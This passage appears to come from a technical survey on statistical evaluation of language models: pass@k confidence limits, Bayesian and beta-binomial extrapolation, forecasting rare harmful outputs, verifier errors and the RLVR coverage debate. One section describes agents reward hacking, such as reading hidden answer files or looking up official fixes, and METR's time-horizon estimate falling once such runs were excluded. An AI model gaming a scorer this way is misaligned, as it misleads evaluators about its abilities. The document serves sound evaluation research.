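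Even this treats the tasks as independent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues that tasks in the same application share menus and navigation, so an agent that fails one is likely to fail others. The paper also objects to using pass@k for computer-use agents, because a failed run may already have changed files or sent messages. On a benchmark that resets to the same state each time, pass@k equals the success rate of a system that stores one successful run and replays it blindly. This objection is serious if the score is supposed to predict reliability in use, but less so for an attacker who can practise on a private copy.

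Accounting for uncertainty can change what a comparison supports. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 points in each of five areas. For pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% intervals for the overall difference included zero. The results fit the view that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, but they don't rule out a modest change in how many tasks it could solve.

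### What zero successes leave open

If none of the n attempts succeeds, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper limit on pass@k instead.

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, drops to 5%. If p were any higher, a run of n failures would have been less likely than one in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

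upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures the limit is 2.95%. A common shortcut is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The corresponding limit on pass@k comes from putting this p into the usual formula:

upper limit on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

With n = 100 and k = 1,000, the second term is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. A model can therefore fail a hundred times in a row and still be practically certain to succeed within a thousand attempts.

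To bring the limit on pass@1000 down to 5%, the evaluator needs 0.05^(1000/n) to be at least 0.95. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

n ≥ 1,000 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 1,000 × 58.404 = 58,404

The ratio of the logarithms does not depend on k, so showing that pass@k is at most 5% takes about 58 times k failed attempts, which is a lot for a single task.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on pass@100 | Upper limit on pass@1000 |
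|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 58,404 | 0.0051% | 0.5% | 5% |

A tester who makes exactly k attempts and sees no success can say only that pass@k is probably below 95%.

Testing a set of tasks can put a tighter limit on average pass@k than testing one task. Singh and Singh apply a standard binomial interval to the number of tasks without a success, treating the tasks as random draws from a larger population. If a model fails all 100 attempts on each of 20 such tasks, the same 5% rule puts its average pass@100 over that population below 14%. This limit is much lower than the 95% for a single task because all 20 tasks gave the same result. One task in ten could still be easy for the model, so the limit offers little reassurance if success on any one task would cause serious harm.

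All these limits apply to p as the test measures it, including any grading errors. If the grader rejects half of all correct solutions, the limit on the model's real success rate is twice the limit on the measured p.

### Bayesian estimators

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs about p before the test, and update it with the results. A uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, it becomes a beta distribution with a = c + 1 and b = n − c + 1. The average of this distribution is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so zero successes no longer give an estimate of zero or an error of zero.

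Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with this estimate of p, averaged over the questions and reported with an interval. Their version also handles partial credit. They show that under a uniform prior the estimate always ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores, so in the ordinary case it adds only the interval.

Researchers tested how soon rankings settle by running models 80 times on each question from four mathematics competitions. For 11 models, the Bayesian ranking took an average of 44.2 attempts per question to settle on one competition and 27.1 on another, while the best versions of pass@k took about 69.5 and 48.5. However, the comparison favours the Bayesian method because the target ranking was the order of average scores after 80 attempts. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so two models whose coverage curves cross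 should change places as k grows. The results are a good reason not to use pass@k to find the model that is right most often, but they have little bearing on what a persistent attacker could get out of a model.

Such an evaluator can still use the updated distribution by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. After two successes in 200 attempts, a uniform prior gives 70% for pass@100, between the plug-in and unbiased estimates. After no successes, the answer depends largely on the choice of prior. The uniform prior gives 33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 18%. For the same data, the unbiased estimate is 0% and the 95% upper limit is 78%.

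The effect persists with far more data. Singh and Singh reanalysed 10,000 attempts by the larger Llama 3 model at each of 140 CodeContests problems, 87 of which it never solved. Coverage at 1,000 attempts is 28.7% using the raw success rates and 32.2% with a correction based on the Jeffreys prior. The correction assigns each unsolved problem a p of about 0.005%, or a 5% chance of success in 1,000 attempts, and 10,000 failures are too few to tell whether that is too high.

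Evaluators could also build a prior from earlier results, such as those of a model's previous version. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, a small amount of older data improved rankings when the new model had made few attempts, but too much of it made them worse once more attempts were available. A successor paper, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), took the prior from a single greedy answer to each question, in which the model always picks the most likely token. For 20 models with one ordinary attempt per question, this reduced the variance of the rankings by 16% to 52%. It did not help on the hardest competition, and across all four competitions combined it lowered agreement with the 80-attempt ranking from 0.865 to 0.786, where 1 is a perfect match. Safety evaluators have a further reason for caution, because a prior from a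 weaker predecessor lowers the estimate just when a new model can do something the old one could not.

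## Predicting results for more attempts than the budget allows

The unbiased estimator cannot be computed when k exceeds the number of attempts made at each task, and many evaluators have this problem. An evaluator with 128 tasks and enough money for 10,000 attempts can try each task about 78 times. If a determined user could try a task a thousand times, the evaluator has to extrapolate the coverage curve beyond the data.

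Kazdan and colleagues compared three ways to predict results for more attempts than the budget allows. One extends the curve directly. The other two estimate how p, the per-attempt success probability, varies across tasks and calculate coverage from that.

### A straight line through the logarithms

The direct method estimates coverage at every k the data allow, plots its logarithm against the logarithm of k, and finds the straight line that fits best:

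log(coverage) ≈ h + g × log k

The constants g and h are the slope and height of the line. A rising line has no upper limit, so the predicted coverage eventually passes 100%, sometimes quickly. In the earlier example where p follows a beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, coverage is 10% with one attempt and 45% with ten. A line through these two points predicts 206% with a hundred attempts, but the true figure is 80%.

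Kazdan and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues as a source of this straight-line method, but Brown and colleagues' power law applies a second logarithm, which keeps its predictions below 100%. Fitted to the same two points, it predicts 76% with a hundred attempts and 91% with a thousand, compared with true figures of 80% and 93%. The poor results Kazdan and colleagues report for the straight line may therefore not apply to the original formula.

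Some of their objections apply to both versions. Least-squares fitting assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but these points are neither. If a task has had some successes and some failures, its estimated pass@k at one value of k determines the estimate at every other, so 78 points on the chart provide far less information than 78 independent measurements would. The noise also grows with k. In the earlier example with p = 1% and a hundred attempts, the standard deviation was 48 percentage points at k = 100 but is only 1 point at k = 1.

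The curve may also bend after the last measured point. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with an unsolved share that is the sum of two power laws. If the share after k attempts were 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, the first term would make up most of it at first but shrink faster than the second. A power law fitted to the values at one and ten attempts would predict that 0.36% of tasks remain unsolved after a thousand attempts. The true share would be 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term.

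### Fitting a distribution of difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues had fitted a beta distribution to binned success rates. Their method calculates the success rate c/n for each task and sorts the tasks into bins by this rate. It then chooses the a and b that make the observed bin counts most likely, which means maximising:

sum over bins of (number of tasks in the bin) × log(probability of the bin under the beta distribution)

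The bins are needed because many tasks have a measured rate of exactly zero, where the density formula does not work. Schaeffer and colleagues also allowed the distribution's upper limit to be below 1, setting it at (n + 1)/n times the highest measured rate, but Kazdan and colleagues found that this did not improve predictions.

The method errs by treating measured success rates as true ones. With ten attempts each, tasks with a p of 0.1%, 1% and 3% will usually all show zero successes and land in the same lowest bin. Kazdan and colleagues drew 10,000 values of p uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated a hundred attempts for each. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, overstating the number of nearly impossible tasks, which makes its coverage forecasts too low. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, used the fit to estimate the slope of the curve and did not offer it as a forecast beyond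 n.

Kazdan and colleagues' own method works with the counts themselves. If p follows a beta distribution over the tasks, the number of successes on a randomly chosen task follows a beta-binomial distribution:

probability of c successes in n attempts = C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b)

The method picks the a and b that maximize the product of these probabilities over all the tasks. Putting those values into the earlier coverage formula, 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b), gives the forecast.

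For a task with no successes, the beta-binomial formula reduces to B(a, b + n)/B(a, b), the chance that a task drawn from the distribution fails n times in a row. Ten failures therefore count as weak evidence that a task is hard, and a thousand as strong evidence. The number of attempts can also differ between tasks, so the evaluator can decide which tasks to attempt again as results come in.

### Sending the next attempt to the hardest task

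At large k, coverage depends almost entirely on the tasks with p near zero. Whether a task has a p of 25% or 75% makes no difference to coverage at a thousand attempts, so further attempts at it are mostly wasted. Kazdan and colleagues' procedure moves them elsewhere:

1. Set the counts of attempts and successes to zero for every task.
2. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
3. Among those, choose the task with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
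4. Make one attempt at that task and update its counts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Fit a and b to the final counts and calculate the predicted coverage at k.

Each task first gets one attempt. Further attempts rotate among the unsolved tasks, and solved tasks get more only once every task has been solved. If even one task is impossible, solved tasks never get another attempt.

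To justify the idea, Kazdan and colleagues worked out the best allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming the evaluator already knew every p. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to:

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1))

A task should get the most attempts when its chance of being solved in a single attempt, p, is 1/(2k), where k is the number of attempts the prediction covers. For k = 1,000, that is 0.05%. Such a task should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a p of 1%, which is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts.

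In one simulation, half of 100 tasks had a 30% chance of being solved on each attempt and the other half were impossible, so coverage could never exceed 50%. When attempts were spread evenly, the forecasts were too high and improved slowly as the budget grew, because each impossible task had too few failures to distinguish it from a hard one. Adaptive sampling brought the forecasts close to the true value with a much smaller budget. Kazdan and colleagues found that it had little advantage when most tasks were hard, because there were few easy tasks from which to reassign attempts. This is common in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a model may fail nearly every task.

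### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tested the three methods on existing records of model attempts. For each dataset, the records covered three to six models and 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The team gave each method a small part of the records and compared its forecasts of coverage at 10 to 1,000 attempts with the coverage calculated from the full records.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of that small part. The caption of its main chart gives 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 for each of 128 problems. The description of the experiment gives a total of between 10 and 1,000, but ten attempts are too few to try each of a hundred problems once. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 1 to 100 attempts per problem. The team probably used this range, which fits both the chart and the maps of prediction error. Even the largest of these budgets is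 about 1% of the full record.

On CodeContests and MATH, the straight line did worst. It often predicted coverage above 100%, which the team capped at 100% before calculating the error. The binned fit did better but consistently underestimated coverage at large k. The beta-binomial method with adaptive sampling came closest, and for some models its mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual coverage) was less than a tenth of the others'. It also came closest on a dataset that tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

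These results don't separate the effects of the two improvements, because only the beta-binomial fit received adaptively chosen attempts. Kazdan and colleagues say the benefit of adaptive sampling alone was hard to isolate on their real data. They separated the two effects in a simulation with 64 tasks, values of p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The table gives the typical error of the forecast for 1,000 attempts, which is the square root of their reported mean squared error.

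| Method | Attempts spread evenly | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

Most of the improvement here comes from the better fit. But an even spread between 0 and 1 is a beta distribution with a = b = 1, so the true distribution was certain to be one the method could fit. In a separate test on refusals of harmful requests, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same likelihood to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in formula.

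The method works only if attempts are independent and p is fixed. The test data also provide almost no information about tasks with a p below one in 10,000. For example, a task with a p of one in 100,000 would fail all 10,000 recorded attempts 90% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that developers need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

The remaining limitation is that the beta distribution gives no task a p of exactly zero, so predicted coverage approaches 100% as k grows, even for a set that contains impossible tasks. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that allows some share of tasks to have p = 0, but the evaluator then has to estimate that share from tasks the model has failed on every attempt.

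### What a small number of attempts leaves undecided

Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 50 tasks and none succeeds. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, could be zero for every task or 0.1% for every task. If p is 0.1%, all 500 attempts would still fail 61% of the time (0.999^500), so the result is hardly evidence against that value. Yet with 10,000 attempts at each task, coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) would be 0% if p is zero and over 99.9% if p is 0.1%.

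None of the three methods can predict results for more attempts when every task has zero successes. Zero coverage has no logarithm, so there is no line to fit. The binned fit has only one occupied bin. The beta-binomial likelihood keeps rising as the parameter a shrinks towards zero, so a has no best value, and the software stops at whatever lower limit its programmer chose. Adaptive sampling doesn't help, because the tasks are all tied and keep receiving equal numbers of attempts.

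More attempts help, but slowly. About 3,000 straight failures, or 60 per task, would rule out the possibility that p is 0.1% on every task, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would not rule out a p of 0.01%, which would give 63% coverage with 10,000 attempts per task. Ruling that out would take about 30,000 straight failures.

The uncertainty remains even when some attempts succeed. Singh and Singh explain that success counts from n attempts per task can be used to estimate the averages over tasks of p, p², and so on up to p^n, where p is a task's success probability, but nothing else about how p varies. Coverage at k depends on the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains powers of p up to p^k. If k is larger than n, the forecast depends on averages that the counts don't provide, so the evaluator has to assume a distribution for p, such as the beta distribution.

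Suppose an evaluator attempts each task three times, and zero, one, two and three successes each occur on a quarter of the tasks. This could happen if p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. It could also happen if p were 21.1% for half the tasks and 78.9% for the other half. After a hundred attempts per task, about 1% of the tasks would remain unsolved in the first case, compared with about one in 40 billion in the second. Testing a million more tasks three times each could not distinguish the two cases. A fourth attempt at each task could, but the evaluator would need thousands of tasks, because the shares with no success would be 20.0% and 19.4%.

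How much this matters depends on the tasks. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' record of 10,000 attempts to calculate every value of coverage at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the counts from 16 or 64 attempts per task.

| Model and tasks | Coverage at 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts | Range consistent with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama 3, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
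| Larger Llama 3, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5% to over 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| Larger Llama 3, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Larger Llama 3, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

With 16 attempts, the CodeContests data fit both a model that solves under a quarter of the problems and one that solves nearly half. With 64, the ranges shrink almost to single values. The calculation assumes an unlimited number of tasks with the same mix of difficulty. With a hundred or so real tasks, chance variation in the counts would widen every range.

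Singh and Singh also checked the beta-binomial forecast against this record, fitting it to the counts expected from 64 attempts. On GSM8K it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while their estimate from the full record was about 0.2%. The larger Llama 3 model had a p above 20% on every problem except one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000. A smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems could not account for this outlier. Measured in coverage, the error is only 0.2 percentage points and would look excellent in Kazdan and colleagues' test. On MATH the forecast erred in the other direction, putting the smaller model's coverage at 91.3%, about two percentage points too low. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates in a test of dangerous capabilities.

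Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report three things separately: what they measured directly, the range of values consistent with the counts, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution.

### Forecasting from the prompts most likely to succeed

An evaluator may also need to extrapolate over prompts. A model that behaves well on a thousand test prompts may receive a billion in use, and a few of those may be far more likely than the test prompts to produce a harmful answer. Someone who rewrites the prompt before every attempt is also drawing from a large pool of prompts, each with its own probability p of producing a harmful answer.

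Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured p for each prompt in a small test set and forecast the highest p in a much larger one. They called p the elicitation probability and converted it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line:

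log(share of prompts above the score) = q − r × score

Jones and colleagues fitted q and r to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/N gives the score that one prompt in N should exceed:

forecast score = (q + log N) / r

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has a p above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%, that factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give a forecast that one prompt in 100,000 has a p above 2%. This method works even if the test set contains no harmful answers.

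The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for dangerous information, using Claude models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would take actions such as seeking power, the average error was 5 percentage points.

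Most of these results rely on token probabilities. Jones and colleagues chose a specific answer and calculated the exact probability that the model would write it, which takes only one pass through the model, however small that probability is. An evaluator whose interface doesn't provide token probabilities cannot do this. The calculation also misses correct answers that are worded differently.

A version that needs only the model's outputs estimates p by repeated sampling. The team tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts and sampled 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 for topics where fewer than ten prompts had produced any success, for a total of at least a million outputs. Forecasts of the highest p were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. Many but not all of the plots were roughly straight at the top.

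Sampling also misses the very small probabilities that make the method attractive. With 100 outputs, the lowest rate above zero that an evaluator can record is 1%. A prompt with a p of 0.1% produces no successes 90% of the time, so the example above would provide almost no data for fitting a line. Jones and colleagues suggest saving attempts by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among those with the highest p, but they did not test this.

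### Newer work on rare results

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined where Jones and colleagues' forecasts go wrong. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the highest scores, because of which forecasts fitted to ten points tend to be too high. The rest depends on the model and the prompts. The line may curve beyond the test set, or the prompts in actual use may include a rare and dangerous kind that the test set missed by chance. In the second case, the test scores contain no information about the danger, and the forecast can be far too low.

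Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates when they took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Their remedy is to retrain the model until its rare failures become easier to predict, but an external evaluator with black-box access cannot retrain the model.

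Other researchers make the rare result more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a copy of the model altered to produce harmful answers more often. The method weights each answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the copy's probability. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a small p from far fewer samples, but creating the copy requires access to the model's internals.

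*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model's responses pass a chosen threshold, using only prompts and responses. The method runs a batch of prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, and generates variations of those prompts for the next batch. It repeats this until enough responses pass the threshold, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round by the fraction of the final batch that passed. If it kept the top 10% three times and 20% of the final batch passed, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

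Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a score, such as response length, that shows how close each unsuccessful attempt came, so it doesn't work with a unit test that only passes or fails. The prompts came from an artificial pool, which the team built by choosing tokens with another model's help, and the team warns against reading the estimates as rates in ordinary use.

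## What one success among many attempts shows about a model

Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts. If the success is genuine, then p, the chance of solving the task in a single attempt, is above zero, which no number of failures could have settled. The size of p is still mostly uncertain. Its usual 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from an average of one success every 40,000 attempts to one every 180.

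Whether one success among many attempts counts as being able to do the task depends on who makes the attempts. One success is enough for a user who can easily check answers, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a low success rate may still matter if an attacker has the resources to keep trying. But a model that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 is almost useless to someone who has to act on its first answer. The one success may also be a lucky guess, or a wrong answer that the checker passed.

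### Lucky guesses

On a question with four answer options, a random guesser is right 25% of the time. The probability that ten guesses are all wrong is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so the guesser's pass@10 is about 94%. Guessing helps much less on other kinds of task.

| What the guesser has to get right | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two options | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
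| One of four options | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Eight unit tests, each with a one-in-ten chance | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Coverage on multiple-choice questions can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores zero at any k, while one that guesses at random soon approaches 100%. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the single-attempt success rate with the 25% expected from guessing, or by leaving such questions out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the multiple-choice questions from two visual benchmarks before comparing models over many attempts in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

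The third row of the table resembles AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers in that range. But models guess small numbers and numbers that appear in the question more often than others, so the real baseline for some problems is well above 0.1%.

Code is harder to guess because one program has to give the right output on every test, so the chances of guessing each output multiply. The last row assumes that the tests are independent. They wouldn't be if all eight expected the answer "true", because a program that always prints "true" would pass them all. Formal proofs leave even less room for luck because the task already states what the model has to prove, so there is no answer to guess, and the proof checker examines every step.

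A model can guess the answer to a maths problem when that answer is short, so someone has to read the reasoning to check whether a success is genuine. Brown and colleagues did this for 105 GSM8K solutions in which the smaller Llama 3 model had reached the benchmark's answer, and found the reasoning valid in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid and one was not. The other three came from a problem with a wrong answer key, so the model got credit for reaching the same wrong answer. Guessing therefore explains few of the successes on these school-level problems. It could explain a larger share when a model succeeds only once in several thousand attempts, because genuine solutions are then so rare.

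### Choosing an answer without a verifier

A tester with an answer key can find the one correct answer among 1,000, but a user who doesn't know the answer has to choose some other way. For that user, coverage is only an upper limit on how often they will be right.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer from many attempts: a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer; a reward model, which is trained separately to score answers and picks the highest-scoring one; and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts at MATH, the smaller Llama 3 model's coverage rose to 98.44%, but the largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three levelled off somewhere between one hundred and several hundred attempts. Majority voting levelled off because a correct answer that appears five times in 10,000 cannot win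 a vote.

Newer selection methods do better on some subjects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed published answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, together with verdicts on them from eight language-model judges and scores from 19 reward models. The answer with the best combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer chosen this way was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a method that asked a single judge.

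Asking more judges does not reliably help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine made almost no difference on MATH-500, but it added 4.8 percentage points on GPQA when the model made 64 attempts.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

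Between a perfect answer key and no verifier at all are checks that are usually right, such as unit tests. Let t be the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct, called the precision, is:

precision = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

If a model solves a task on 0.1% of attempts, 100,000 attempts produce 100 correct answers and 99,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones will accept 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones. About ten in eleven accepted answers are therefore wrong, although the checker gives the right verdict 99% of the time.

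More attempts can't raise the precision. If the user picks at random from the accepted answers, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct one is the precision multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. For this example, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance that a correct answer exists | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
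| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The flawed checker does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, but it caps the result at 9% when there are many. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.1%, the same as p, so a model that succeeds less often needs a more accurate checker.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of such tasks, then ran them on much more thorough tests. Some failed on inputs that the standard tests had left out, such as an empty list. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed the error because they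 contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

The researchers also worked out when a user should stop trying. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison, even if attempts were free. If the harm was great enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

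Iyengar's results appear to show the opposite pattern, but they measure how often wrong programs pass. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right and so pass more easily, but it writes far fewer of them, so the share of its passing programs that are wrong can still be lower. If Vicuna-7B wrote correct programs 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 5% of GPT-4o's. An evaluator who measured a checker's error rate on last year's model should measure it again on this year's.

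These ceilings apply to a user who takes one accepted answer and stops. Someone who can check the accepted answers again is much more likely to end up with a correct one. In the example where p is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts leave about eleven accepted answers, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is correct. That is good enough for an attacker who can try all eleven on a private copy of the software, but probably not for someone who needs weeks in a laboratory to test each one.

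The same errors inflate an evaluator's own scores. With this checker, the model appears to succeed in 1.1% of attempts when the true rate is 0.1%, and the estimated pass@100 is 67% when the true value is 10%. But an evaluator with only a handful of successes can usually examine each one by hand.

### Successes that exploit the scorer

A wrong answer may pass by accident, but a model can also pass by using a shortcut in the task or the scorer, without demonstrating the behaviour the test is meant to measure. OpenAI's playbook calls this reward hacking. For example, an agent might find a file with the hidden answers, or look up the official fix in the history of the software project it is supposed to repair.

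Every attempt gives the model another chance to exploit the scorer. Suppose a model cannot solve a task but exploits the scorer in 0.5% of attempts. The chance that the evaluator has recorded a success is 5% after ten attempts and 92% after 500. As the number of attempts grows, measured coverage approaches the share of tasks that the model can either solve or exploit, and the evaluator cannot tell the two apart from the score alone. A first success on the 800th attempt also deserves more suspicion than one on the first, because a model that can readily solve the task would probably have done so sooner.

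The effect can be large even without hundreds of attempts. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it expects an agent to succeed at a set rate. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the runs and found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much this affects the result.

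In security tests, it can be hard to judge whether a shortcut should count as a success, because finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill. A useful check is whether the shortcut would exist outside the evaluation. A real company's network may well have a forgotten password in an old file, but it won't have a scoring script that the agent can edit.

### Rare successes and reasoning training

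Even a genuine one-in-a-thousand success might be either a curiosity or an early sign of what the model could do routinely after more training. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, in a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Many of them blame RLVR for coverage shrinkage.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. For maths, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original, or base, models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.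 In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% on the problems used for training but lowered pass@256. The researchers saw the same pattern on programming and visual problems.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach and adds no new ones. On AIME, the base models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions solved. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' written solutions, although this check covered only two problems. However, training on worked solutions from a stronger model produced a higher pass@k than the base model's at every k tested, where pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

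If this conclusion is right, evaluators have more reason to take rare successes seriously, because RLVR can turn some of them into common ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce when no attempt at a problem is correct, but argues that training in stages can overcome this.

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that the training had been too short and too narrow. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that found new reasoning patterns after RLVR but also a loss of coverage. That team suspected that earlier experiments had stuck to one subject and stopped before the models could explore. Another team reported higher pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had tried giving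 the model 32 practice attempts per problem instead of 8, which helped a little, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much larger training runs would prevent this.

Wen and colleagues replied that base models outscore trained ones at large k by reaching correct answers through bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a language model also rates the reasoning as sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

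Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. These samples are tiny, but on similarly hard GSM8K problems the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The base models also overtook the trained models on programming tasks, where guessing rarely works.

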